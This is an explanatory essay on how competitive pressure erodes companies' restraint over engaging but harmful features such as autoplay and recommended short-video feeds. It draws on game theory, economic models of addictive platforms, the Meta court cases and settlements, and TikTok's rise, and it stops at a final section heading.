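# How Competition Erodes Restraint in the Design of Engaging Products, from Social Media to AI Assistants

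## Why one company's restraint can fail in a competitive market

Many apps earn more money the longer people use them, and some of the features that prolong use also harm users. A company that leaves out such a feature may lose users to competitors that keep it, and those users then encounter the feature anyway. Economists have described the same problem in child labour and company accounting, and AI researchers have raised it about the safety of AI systems.

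Autoplay, which starts the next video without the viewer pressing anything, is a simple example. *Where to find YouTube's autoplay settings and how to turn it off* (Holt, 2026) reports that YouTube's autoplay was still typically on by default in September 2026. Suppose a video platform considers removing autoplay because viewers stay up later than they meant to, while its rivals keep theirs. The platform's managers expect viewing to fall, since that is the point of the change, but they do not know whether viewers will spend those hours sleeping or watching videos on a rival platform.

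A deployer is a company or person who puts a product in front of users and decides how it behaves. In this example, the deployer is the video platform. Design restraint is a deployer's choice to leave out or weaken a feature that would raise use or revenue but harm users. Engagement means measured use, such as time spent, sessions, messages or return visits. Diversion is the share of users or time leaving one product that goes to a particular rival. If viewers cut 100 hours from the platform and spend 30 of them on TikTok, diversion to TikTok is 30%. Competitive erosion is the loss of design restraint because rivals without it gain users or revenue, or because the deployer expects them to. That expectation alone can lead a company to keep autoplay before any user has left.

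### A game with two companies

Imagine two video companies, each deciding whether to have autoplay. The numbers below are invented profits, with company A's first and company B's second.

| | B leaves autoplay out | B adopts autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves autoplay out | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A adopts autoplay | 13, 6 | 9, 9 |

If B leaves autoplay out, A earns 13 with autoplay and 10 without it. If B adopts autoplay, A earns 9 with it and 6 without it. A therefore earns more with autoplay whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies adopt it and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to leave autoplay out does not solve it, because each company earns 3 more by breaking the promise.

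A company that adopts autoplay alone gains 3 while its rival loses 4, so the whole gain is business stealing, meaning profit taken from the other company. Once both have autoplay, neither takes users from the other, and both bear its costs, such as complaints and users who quit. A single owner of both companies would leave autoplay out and earn 20 in total, against 19 with autoplay on one product and 18 with it on both. Restraint therefore fails in this game because the companies compete. The table includes harm to users only where it costs the companies money.

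The same order of payoffs appears in discussions of AI. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, two AI companies decide whether to restrict mass persuasion and manipulative marketing. Each company does best if it loosens its rules while the other restricts, and worst if it restricts alone. Both do better if they both restrict than if they both loosen. The scenario is invented, but the concern behind it is older. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, and that responsible development may require companies to solve such problems together.

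This can happen even when managers aren't greedy. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumed that business owners value ethical conduct but, as with most things people buy, want less of it when they are poorer. If one manufacturer hires children and cuts its prices, its competitors' profits fall, and their owners become less willing to pay the extra cost of refusing to do the same. Shleifer concluded that appeals to conscience work best on companies with profits to spare and rarely withstand competition among companies that have none. By that reasoning, a rich platform could accept 6 for some years, while a start-up might fail within months. Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour.

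In theory, more competition does not necessarily mean less restraint. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, modelled suppliers who care about both profit and social welfare. In their model, tougher competition makes a harmful but attractive feature more useful for winning customers, but it also lowers prices, so each customer won brings in less. When companies can set prices freely, the two effects cancel exactly, and competition does not affect how ethically suppliers behave. When prices cannot move, as in their example of apps, more competition erodes ethics if the harmful choice attracts users and strengthens ethics if it repels them. Many video and social apps are closer to this fixed-price case because they charge users nothing, although the number of advertisements works somewhat like a price.

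### What would make restraint stable

The dilemma depends on the payoffs, which a regulator can change. Suppose it fines any company that uses autoplay. If the rival holds back, a company earns 13 minus the fine by adopting autoplay and 10 by holding back. If the rival adopts it, the company earns 9 minus the fine by adopting it too and 6 by holding back. Restraint is the better choice in both cases if the expected fine is above 3. A fine of 12 with a one-in-four chance of enforcement is an expected fine of exactly 3, which leaves each company indifferent.

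Companies may now face penalties of this kind. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) set out a case against Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The Next Web's *The EU says autoplay and infinite scroll are illegal* (2026) put the maximum fine, 6% of global annual revenue, at about $12 billion. Meta disputes the preliminary finding. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and awarded $6 million, Scientific American reported. That sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits against Meta remain open, so the expected cost of keeping such features is much larger than one verdict.

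A company that already has autoplay also faces switching costs if it removes the feature. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026), a game-theory paper, counts development work, fear of losing users and internal inertia among these costs, and argues that they can justify banning a feature where taxing it would not be enough. In the table, if the switching cost is equivalent to 2, the fine has to exceed 5 before either company removes autoplay.

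Unlike a fine, damage to a company's reputation often depends on what its competitors do. Suppose public anger reduces a company's payoff by 4 if it adopts autoplay alone, but neither company loses anything if both adopt it. Adopting alone now earns 9, less than the 10 from holding back. But if the rival has already adopted autoplay, following it still earns 9, while holding back earns 6. The game has two stable outcomes, both restraining and both adopting, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

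A company in a competitive market has reason to make its own restraint conditional on that of its rivals. Meta's proposed settlement with US state attorneys general, announced in August 2026, does this. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, which drops to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. The settlement is less strict about autoplay, which teenagers may switch off and parents may require to be off. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) pointed out that this leaves the burden of choosing with families. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that infinite scroll stays as it was.

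Users can also change the payoffs without help from regulators. If enough of them leave over autoplay, the only company using it might earn 8 while its restrained rival earns 12. With the other payoffs unchanged, each company then does best by holding back, whatever its rival does. Some users do resent the feature. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues surveyed 120 US YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) and found that autoplay and recommendations were the main things that undermined their sense of control. But this resentment changes the payoffs only if users leave because of it.

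Finally, companies can watch each other and respond. Suppose each holds back until the other adopts autoplay, and then adopts it for good. The first to adopt earns an extra 3 in the period before its rival reacts, then loses 1 in every later period (earning 9 instead of 10). If a company values each period's profit at a fraction *d* of the previous period's, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which equals 3 when *d* is 0.75. A company with a higher *d* is better off holding back. Autoplay is easy to see and copy, so a rival should react quickly and restraint should be fairly easy to sustain. Yet autoplay is everywhere, which suggests that the table leaves something out. Perhaps users who switch do not come back, or perhaps the companies would want autoplay even without rivals.

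### More companies, and where their users go

Restraint across a whole market gets harder as the number of companies grows. If each of two companies has a 95% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is about 90%. With 20 such companies, the chance that all hold back falls to about 36% (0.95^20). There is then about a 64% chance that at least one does not, even though each is very likely to. For a 90% chance that all 20 hold back, each would need about a 99.5% chance of doing so.

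The assumption that the 20 companies decide independently is a strong one, because a shared law can make them all more cautious and one company's success with a feature can tempt the other 19 to copy it. The first company to abandon restraint may also mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who all want the common good but each act on their own judgement of whether some step is wise. The step happens more often than it should, because only one agent has to misjudge it. Twenty well-meaning companies could each study autoplay honestly, and the one with the most optimistic estimate of its effects would launch it.

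However, one small company that abandons restraint does little harm unless users move to it, so the share of users who switch matters more than the number of companies. If 20 companies each have 5% of the users and one adopts autoplay, 95% of users are still free of it. If half of the other companies' users then switch to that company, its share rises to 52.5%, and the remaining companies have a reason to adopt autoplay too.

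One company's restraint also achieves less when that company has a small share of users' time. A research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in November 2026 applied the Meta settlement's rules to past records of American teenagers' app use. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Meta's apps made up 19.7% of the teenagers' time on five large platforms. The two-hour cap would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers if it covered Meta alone, and 63.1% if it covered their combined time on all five. On heavy-use days, the cap on Meta alone would have prevented 58 minutes of use per teenager. The records predate the cap, so these figures don't account for teenagers switching to other platforms in response to it. If half of those 58 minutes went to other platforms, the net reduction would be 29 minutes.

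In announcing the settlement, Meta (2026) wrote that when teenagers face limits on one app, "they simply move to another". It gave no figure for how many do, and it has an obvious interest in seeing TikTok and YouTube bound by the same rules.

### Telling competitive erosion from other causes

A harmful feature that every company offers looks the same whether competition spread it or not. Four questions help to tell the difference:

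1. Does the feature raise engagement and harm users?
2. Do users move to rivals that have it?
3. Does the restrained company reverse its decision, or shrink?
4. Would it have held back if it had no rivals?

There is good evidence that autoplay increases engagement, but much less that it causes harm. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 fairly heavy Netflix users in the US for 10 to 17 days, half with autoplay switched off and half with it on. The group without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the other group, and its sessions were almost 18 minutes shorter. That is a large effect for people who had been watching about 50 minutes a day. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, probably because they knew researchers were observing them, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing less. Watching less is only a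 benefit if the viewing was unwanted, and 95% of participants had said beforehand that they felt in control of their time on Netflix.

The experiment did not track how users spent the missing 21 minutes, so diversion remains possible. The list includes shrinking as well as reversal because users who leave a restrained company for a less careful rival are no better protected than if the company had given in. Whether the company would have acted differently without rivals is the hardest question to settle, since nobody can observe the same company in a market without them. The best substitute evidence is what the company did before a rival arrived, what it does in countries where the rival is absent, and what its managers wrote to each other while deciding.

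Erosion is one of five possible explanations, and the simplest of the others is a company's own profit motive. A platform with no rivals might earn 20 without autoplay and 23 with it, because viewers who watch longer see more advertisements. It would add autoplay, so there would be no restraint for competition to erode. The Integrity Institute, a group that works on the design of online platforms, traces compulsive use to a business model built on capturing attention and also describes the result as an arms race. These are separate claims with different remedies. If the business model is enough to cause compulsive use on its own, removing rivals would not prevent it.

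Weak competition can produce the same decline. In *"Enshittification", Explained*, Belleflamme notes that a dominant platform whose users pay nothing tends to exploit its position by letting quality slip, with more advertisements and biased rankings, because users have no better alternative. More competition would help in that case. But Belleflamme also finds a race to the bottom where competition is strong, among Chinese food-delivery companies that spent billions on discounts while squeezing merchants and riders.

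Users may also want the feature. Participants in the Netflix study disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience outweighed its effects, and some used the service as background noise while crocheting or falling asleep. For them, a platform without autoplay is slightly worse, and if they leave it, competition is working as it should.

Running costs can make it hard to tell why a company adopts or drops a limit on use. Streaming video to someone who has fallen asleep uses bandwidth, and every reply from an AI chatbot uses computing power. A company that charges a flat subscription may therefore limit heavy use to save money and describe the limit as concern for its users. If costs later fall and the company drops the limit, competition will seem to have eroded its restraint even if rivals played no part.

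## When competition makes products more addictive, and when it does not

In the autoplay game, each company either included autoplay or left it out, and the profits were invented. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) instead derives platforms' choices from the behaviour of a user with limited time. Each platform chooses how addictive to be, and a rival can lead it to become more or less addictive, depending mainly on whether the user has time to spare.

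### How the model works

Each platform first sets its addictiveness, *d*. The user sees these levels and decides which platforms to join, then divides up to *A* hours among them, spending *a* hours on a given platform. The platforms are free and earn money from advertising, so each wants as much of the user's time as it can get.

A higher *d* makes a platform less worth joining but makes each further minute on it more tempting. Habit can have both effects. Someone who watches videos every night gets little from the first half-hour, which only satisfies the habit, and so wants to carry on. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a far-sighted self decides whether to join, knowing that a short-sighted self will later decide how long to stay. Their user therefore foresees the risk of overusing an app and may avoid it for that reason. The model does not suit people who can join an addictive app and then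 use it carefully.

One formula with these properties is *u* = 1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)), where *u* is the user's benefit from the platform, or utility, and e is about 2.72. An hour is worth 0.63 on a platform with *d* = 0 but only 0.39 on one with *d* = 0.5, as if the first half-hour did not count. But at the end of that hour, further use is worth 0.61 per hour on the addictive platform and 0.37 on the other.

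### Two platforms and two hours

Suppose the user has two hours (*A* = 2) and little else to do with them. If two platforms both set *d* = 0, the user spends an hour on each, and total utility is 1.26.

Now platform 1 raises its *d* to 0.5. The user shifts time towards it until an extra minute is worth the same on both platforms, which happens at 1.25 hours on platform 1 and 0.75 on platform 2. The user's utility falls to 1.06, but quitting platform 1 and spending both hours on platform 2 would give only 0.86, so the user stays. Platform 1 has gained a quarter of an hour through pure business stealing, since all of it came from platform 2. If platform 1 later gave up the feature, all of that time would return to platform 2, a diversion of 100%.

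Platform 1 could go as high as about 0.87 before the user left, provided its rival stayed at 0. But platform 2 has the same reason to raise its own *d*, and if both went to 0.87, the user would drop one of them. In equilibrium, where neither platform gains by changing its choice, the user is only just willing to keep both:

2(1 − e^(−(1 − *d*))) = 1 − e^(−(2 − *d*))

The left side is the utility of an hour on each platform, and the right side is the utility of two hours on one. Both sides equal about 0.77 when *d* is about 0.51. A platform would lose the user if it set *d* higher, and would lose time to its rival if it set *d* lower. Each platform ends up with one hour, the same as when both set *d* = 0, but the user's utility has fallen from 1.26 to 0.77.

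A single platform would get both hours without any addictive features. If it set *d* = 0, the user's utility would be 0.86, so this user is better off with one platform than with two competing ones, despite less variety. The user would do best if one company owned both platforms, because that company would gain nothing by shifting time from one to the other, and the user would keep the full 1.26.

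The single platform gets both hours at any *d* up to 2, so it chooses 0 only because Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the level best for the user. If it picked the worst of these levels instead, competition would help the user. The assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost money to build, because a platform that already has all the user's time would not pay for them.

Adding a competitor can also make the user better off. Adding a third platform to the same example lowers *d* to about 0.22 and raises the user's utility to about 1.09, because the user can more easily do without any one platform. The user's utility would be higher still, at 1.46, if a single owner ran all three platforms instead of having them compete.

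The result also depends on the user dividing time between platforms. If the user could join only one, platforms would compete to be the one most worth joining, and *d* would be 0.

### When the user has time to spare

In the example above, addictive features could not lengthen the user's total time online, because the user already spent both hours on the platforms. Ichihashi and Kim also consider a user who has other things to do. Suppose each hour online means giving up other activities worth 0.5 to the user. On a single platform with *d* = 0, the user would stop after about 0.69 hours. Even a platform with no rival can now get more of the user's time by being more addictive.

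The table shows the outcome for three amounts of available time. The user's gain is utility minus the cost of the time spent.

| Time available | One platform | Two competing platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | *d* = 0, user gains 0.14 | *d* = 0.05, user gains 0.11 |
| One hour | *d* = 0.31, user gains 0 | *d* = 0.16, user gains 0.07 |
| Two hours | *d* = 0.31, user gains 0 | *d* = 0.31, user gains 0 |

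If the user has half an hour, they run out of time before losing interest, and competition only adds business stealing. If the user has one hour, a single platform raises *d* until the user is barely willing to join. A rival limits how far a platform can raise *d*, because a user who quits one platform can spend the time on the other. If the user has two hours, there is enough time for both platforms, so each acts as it would without a rival.

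Competition gives platforms a reason to be more addictive, to take time from each other, and a reason to be less addictive, to keep users from leaving. The first reason dominates when time is scarce, meaning that a more addictive design cannot add much to the total time people spend on platforms. Time is scarce in this sense if autoplay mostly keeps people from opening a different app. If autoplay keeps them from sleeping, it adds to total use, so a platform without rivals would want it too.

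All this applies only to features that users would rather do without. A better film catalogue makes a service both more worth joining and more absorbing, and Ichihashi and Kim find that competition over such features improves quality regardless of how much time users have. Platforms can earn advertising revenue from engagement whether it comes from better content or addictive design. *If It’s Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) therefore examines how much platforms that earn money from attention invest in each.

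### Development costs, time limits and prices

Addictive features usually cost money to develop, which gives platforms a shared interest in limiting them. In the example of the user with two free hours, if a platform must spend *d*² to reach addictiveness level *d*, measured in the same units as its hours of attention, both platforms now choose *d* = 0.25. Each still gets one hour but spends 0.06 to get it, and the user's utility is 1.06 when it could have been 1.26. An agreement to leave the features out would benefit both platforms and the user.

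Ichihashi and Kim prove a more general version of the prisoner's dilemma in the autoplay game. If addictiveness is expensive enough, competing platforms choose more of it than a joint owner would, even when the user has unlimited time. In that case, capping all the platforms at the joint owner's level would raise every platform's profit.

Limits on users' time have less predictable effects. In the table, cutting the available time from two hours to one lowers *d* on two competing platforms from 0.31 to 0.16 and raises the user's gain from 0 to 0.07. For the user who gives up nothing by spending two hours on the platforms, the same cut lowers *d* from 0.51 to 0.17, but utility still falls from 0.77 to 0.56. That user was already short of time and loses more from the lost hour than they gain from better design. Ichihashi and Kim prove that some limit helps when users were not already using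 all their available time.

When platforms compete, a limit on total time cannot remove addictive design completely, because they can still compete for the time the limit allows. Separate limits on each platform can remove it. If the user may spend at most an hour on each of the two platforms, neither can take time from the other, so both can settle at *d* = 0 and the user gets the full 1.26. Both platforms need a limit, because if only platform 1 has one, platform 2 can still raise its *d* to 0.5 and take a quarter of an hour from platform 1, as before. Meta's two-hour default limit for teenagers has this weakness.

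Users could limit their own time, but in the model they don't. One person's limit is too small to change how a platform designs its product, so each user keeps all their time available, even though they would all be better off if everyone set a limit.

Charging users is another way to remove the incentive. If platforms earn a fixed price and nothing from attention, they set *d* = 0, because they can charge more for a better product. Yet the user may be worse off. In the two-hour example, a second platform is worth 0.40 to the user (1.26 minus 0.86), so each platform can charge about 0.40. The user keeps about 0.47 after paying both, compared with 0.77 on the free, addictive platforms. A single paid platform would charge 0.86, leaving the user no net benefit.

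Addictive platforms leave the user better off than harmless ones because they have to offer more to keep the user from quitting. When *d* is high, an extra hour on either platform is worth more, so a user who quits one has more to gain by moving that time to the other.

The prediction that paid services will not be addictive looks too strong. Ichihashi and Kim give Netflix as an example of a service that earns money by charging users, but Netflix has autoplay, which increased viewing in the experiment described earlier. In their model, the user pays once, before using the service, whereas real subscribers decide every month whether to renew. A company may expect heavy viewers to cancel less often.

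### When some users ignore the harm

Ichihashi and Kim assume that users foresee the harm and that platforms are equal. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. It models a dominant platform, the incumbent, and a smaller rival, the entrant. Each chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, meaning content that keeps users on the platform longer but leaves them worse off. If both choose the same share, all users prefer the incumbent, perhaps because it has more data and better recommendations. Each user joins at most one platform. Rational users consider the harm when choosing a platform, while naive users ignore it.

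The incumbent has to decide whether rational users are worth keeping. In a numerical example from Banchio and colleagues, a user spends 7.2 units of time on the incumbent when 60% of its feed is harmful, and 8 units when all of it is. The user's true benefit is 1.36 in the first case and −4 in the second. If 10% of users are rational, an incumbent that shows only harmful content loses them but gets 8 units from each of the other 90%, an average of 7.2 across all users in the market. It gets the same average if it stops at 60% and keeps everyone.

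Without an entrant, the incumbent sets harmful content at about 70%. Rational users are then just willing to join, though they gain nothing from it, and average use is 7.4. If a weak entrant could offer rational users a feed worth 1.25 by including no harmful content, the incumbent has to match that value by cutting its own harmful content to about 61%. All users benefit without having to leave the incumbent.

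The benefit disappears if the entrant improves a little more, so that its clean feed is worth more than 1.36. The incumbent can then keep rational users only by cutting harmful content below 60%, which would bring its average use below 7.2. It sometimes does better by giving up on those users and showing the rest only harmful content. Rational users then have no good alternative to the entrant, so the entrant can add harmful content too. Neither platform settles on a fixed feed, because the other could exploit any predictable choice, but the expected share of harmful content jumps on both.

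When users move to a healthier rival, the incumbent's feed can therefore get worse for those who stay. Banchio and colleagues prove that, with users' preferences held fixed, average user welfare is higher when everyone stays with the incumbent than in any equilibrium where some people use the entrant, no matter how small the incumbent's advantage is. To keep everyone, the incumbent must offer enough to stop rational users from leaving, which it no longer has to do once the two groups use different platforms.

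The share of rational users determines the outcome. The next table uses the same incumbent with a stronger entrant, whose clean feed would be worth 3.25.

| Share of rational users | Incumbent alone | Incumbent facing the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 8% | All content harmful. Naive users get −4 and rational users stay away. | The same for naive users. Rational users join the entrant and gain nothing. |
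| Just above 8% | About 70% harmful. Users gain nothing but lose nothing. | The incumbent often shows only harmful content, and users are worse off on average. |
| Above about 14% | About 70% harmful. Users gain nothing but lose nothing. | About 46% harmful. Everyone stays with the incumbent and gets 3.25. |

The threshold is 14% because cutting harmful content to 46% reduces each user's time from 8 to about 6.9, or roughly 14%. The incumbent accepts that loss if it would otherwise lose more than 14% of its users. If restraint halved each user's time, more than half of users would have to be rational for the incumbent to accept the loss.

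The 2026 version adds the comparison with a market that has no entrant. The earlier version, *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), had already found that users do better when everyone stays with the incumbent, but it did not show when users would be better off with no entrant at all. It also cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems. If the other 40% are rational in the model's sense, their share is far above 14%, but the 14% comes from illustrative numbers, not measurements of any platform.

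A market can therefore look monopolised, with few users switching, and still be under competitive pressure. In the last row of the table, the entrant has no users, but its presence cuts harmful content from 70% to 46%. Campaigns that teach users about harmful content can also increase the incumbent's market share, because they give it a reason to moderate its feed and win back the users it had given up. However, an entrant with no users may eventually close, which would end its restraining effect.

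For the same reason, policies that help smaller platforms, such as letting users take their data with them, reduce harm while the incumbent still wants to keep everyone but can increase it if they lead the incumbent to give up on rational users. A cap on harmful content reduces this risk. With 10% rational users and a cap of 80%, giving up on them would bring the incumbent an average of only 6.84. It would then prefer to keep everyone until competition forced its harmful content below 42%, compared with 60% without the cap.

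Banchio and colleagues get similar results without naive users. In this case, every user understands the harm, but some are stuck with the incumbent, for example because their friends are there. The incumbent then exploits those who are stuck.

The two models give different results for competition between equal platforms. Banchio and colleagues find that both platforms can end up with no harmful content if enough users are rational. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competing platforms always make their products somewhat addictive, even though the user is fully aware of it. Much of the difference comes from how many platforms each person uses. In Banchio and colleagues' model, users mostly pick one, much like someone who left X for Bluesky, so a harmful platform loses a rational user entirely. Ichihashi and Kim's user keeps several, much like someone who moves between TikTok, YouTube and Instagram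 every evening, and shifts towards the most addictive.

### The argument that weak competition is to blame

Some economists and lawyers think that too little competition is the main cause of addictive design. Scott Morton and Dinielli's *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2020) described addictive content as a "reduction in quality that Facebook's market power allows". Their reasoning is the same as Belleflamme's about dominant platforms that charge users nothing, but they also count heavier data collection and features that make the service hard to put down as declines in quality.

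Scott Morton and Dinielli relied on a UK regulator's figures, in which Facebook and Instagram accounted for 75% of the time people spent on social networks, and no rival had captured more than 5% of the market in a decade. They also pointed out that Facebook promised users privacy when it was competing with MySpace, and argued that it quietly collected their data as it grew. That history supports their argument about privacy better than their argument about addictive design, because they don't compare design in periods of stronger and weaker competition. Facebook's share also depends on which apps count as rivals, and it was only about a fifth in the five-platform data on American teenagers.

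In *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022) explain more fully how competition would help. With more companies in the market, at least one would probably try to win users by being safer. It could advertise to parents, publish measures of its quality or seek good ratings from independent reviewers. But Rosenquist and colleagues accept that users cannot see a platform's true quality and instead choose by how good it seems. They add that a safer company would sell fewer advertisements, and that one charging a subscription would seem to be charging for something its rivals offer free.

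These concessions bring their argument close to the model with naive users. Competition improves design if enough people can recognise a safer product and will move to it, and Rosenquist and colleagues expect advertising and ratings to bring this about. If they don't, Banchio and colleagues' results suggest that more competition would have no effect or would do harm. Ichihashi and Kim raise a different problem, because the user in their model recognises the safer product but still spends more time on the other one.

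Their model also supports the market-power view in one important case. When users have spare time and addictive features are cheap, a platform without rivals makes its product so addictive that users gain nothing from it, and competition makes the product less addictive. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about how much spare time people have and where the extra minutes come from.

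An obvious objection to the market-power view is that feeds did not become calmer when TikTok entered as a strong new rival. Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, reply that TikTok also ranks videos by predicted engagement, and that competitors funded by advertising all have the same incentives. This answer is reasonable, but it puts much of the blame on how competitors earn money rather than on how many there are. Cooper and Arnao therefore suggest rules on manipulative design as well as stronger antitrust enforcement.

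### What evidence could settle it

The most direct test would be to switch off a feature for randomly chosen users of one platform and record how they spend the time they save. Business stealing is strong if they spend most of it on rival apps, but if they sleep or see friends instead, the feature was adding to total use. The Netflix experiment switched autoplay off but did not track what users did with the time they saved.

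The arrival of a new rival offers another test. If the market-power view is right, the incumbent's design should become less harmful. Ichihashi and Kim's model predicts the reverse if users are short of time. In Banchio and colleagues' model, the effect depends on which users leave, so researchers would need to know whether the departing users were those most concerned about harm. Banchio and colleagues suggest that competition between X and newer services such as Threads and Bluesky may fit this pattern, but only as an illustration. They are now designing experiments to measure how much harmful content users see, how aware of it they are and how easily rivals can compete.

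Mergers could help show whether competition makes products more addictive. If companies design addictive apps to take users from rivals, a company that buys a competing app should make both less addictive, because it no longer gains by moving users from one to the other. If market power is the cause, both should become more addictive. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, so researchers could compare how the two apps' features changed after the purchase with how those of independent rivals changed. The comparison would not be conclusive, because smartphone use was growing quickly at the time and every social app was changing.

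Researchers running these tests cannot treat time spent as a measure of users' well-being. Rosenquist and colleagues compare doing so to letting the maker of OxyContin, an addictive painkiller, count the extra pills addicted customers take as a benefit to those customers. Time spent can show which products users went to, but to find out whether users were better off there, researchers also need to measure sleep, mood or regret, or ask users whether they would want the feature switched off.

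## TikTok's rise and Meta's response

When TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, Facebook and Instagram gained a strong rival for people's time. Within three years Meta, which owns both, had begun rebuilding them around the kind of feed TikTok had made popular. Much of the evidence about Meta's reasons comes from court cases. In an antitrust case that went to trial in 2025, Meta argued that it faced fierce competition from TikTok. In trials over harm to teenagers in 2026, a former Meta director blamed that competition for some of the company's choices.

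### From friends' posts to recommended videos

Facebook and Instagram used to show people mainly posts from friends and accounts they followed. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, is instead an endless stream of short videos. An algorithm picks each one by predicting, from the user's past behaviour, what that person will most want to watch next. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that users spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on this feed. TikTok had 93 million monthly US users in September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025.

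In 2019, before TikTok had caught on widely, Meta's staff already attributed almost a quarter of Instagram's annual loss in user time to it. In the first half of 2020, people used Meta's apps 5% less than the company had expected, partly because of TikTok, and Meta expected TikTok's growth to cost it $3 billion in advertising revenue. By 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7% and on Instagram by 4–5%. Those figures include many users who had not downloaded TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the estimated reduction was 17–26%.

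Meta added Reels, its own short recommended videos, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that his team put Reels in every tab of the app. Meta had to train a large AI model and redesign its video player, and it spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 alone. Reels also carried fewer advertisements than the rest of the apps, and TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' posts. Over the previous two years, the share of time they spent on Reels had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

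Other companies did the same. Snap added Spotlight, a feed of short videos, to Snapchat in late 2020, and YouTube brought its version, Shorts, to the US in March 2021. TikTok told Australian regulators that its own videos, Reels and Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable" for users. TikTok also copied its rivals by making it easier to find and message friends, and Mosseri testified that TikTok and Instagram had "met in the middle". Snap's reasons are harder to judge because the court blacked out much of Snap's research on TikTok in the public version of the ruling.

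Boasberg attributed the change only partly to TikTok. He also listed the spread of smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, better recommendation algorithms, friend lists full of people users no longer cared about, and a growing reluctance to post in public. Some of these would probably have pushed Meta towards recommended video even without TikTok.

### Where users went when an app was unavailable

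The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in a market where Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Much of the case therefore depended on how readily users would switch from Facebook and Instagram to those two apps.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recorded how long 6,000 people used each app on their phones for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid one randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and paid a control group a fixed weekly sum. The first group cut its use by about two-thirds. Excluding web browsers, which people use to reach many different sites, YouTube gained the most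 time, whether people cut back on Facebook or Instagram. The other Meta app came second and TikTok third.

YouTube may have come first only because people already used it so much. List therefore divided each app's share of the time people gave up by its usual share of their phone time. For example, if TikTok takes up 5% of someone's phone time and gets 13.5% of the hours they stop spending on Instagram, its ratio is 2.7. Among people who cut back on Instagram, TikTok did have the highest ratio (2.7), followed by YouTube (2.5), Facebook (2.4) and Snapchat (2.1). Among people who cut back on Facebook, Instagram came first (4), followed by TikTok (2.7), YouTube (2.1) and Snapchat (1.9). Because Meta also owns Instagram, it keeps some of the time Facebook loses, so a limit on Facebook alone would reduce Meta's total usage by less than Facebook's own figures suggest.

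Bans and technical failures gave similar results.

| Event | What happened to use of other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube was down for 90 minutes in 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up more than 60% and time on Instagram was up 150% |
| Facebook and Instagram were down for several hours in October 2021 | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
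| TikTok was offline in the US for about half a day in January 2025 | Time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72%, depending on the measure, and time on Facebook by 10% or 12% |

Use of Facebook and Instagram in India might have grown without the ban, so List compared it with a weighted average of other countries where use had followed the same path before the ban. In that comparison group, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose by about 25%. If use before the ban is set at 100, time on Instagram reached about 250 in India and 125 in the comparison group, so Indians spent about twice as long on Instagram as they would have at the comparison group's rate of growth. India is also the table's only evidence of long-term effects, which may differ from how people behave during an outage they expect to end within hours.

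These results show that the apps compete for the same time, but not how users respond to a particular design. People in the experiment didn't leave Instagram because it had become calmer, and users in India didn't leave TikTok by choice. The best evidence on design is that users moved to TikTok before Meta had Reels. The rankings also don't show how much of the time people gave up went to other apps rather than to sleep or friends. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, that split largely determines whether competition makes platforms more addictive.

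### Why a ruling for Meta supports the competition argument

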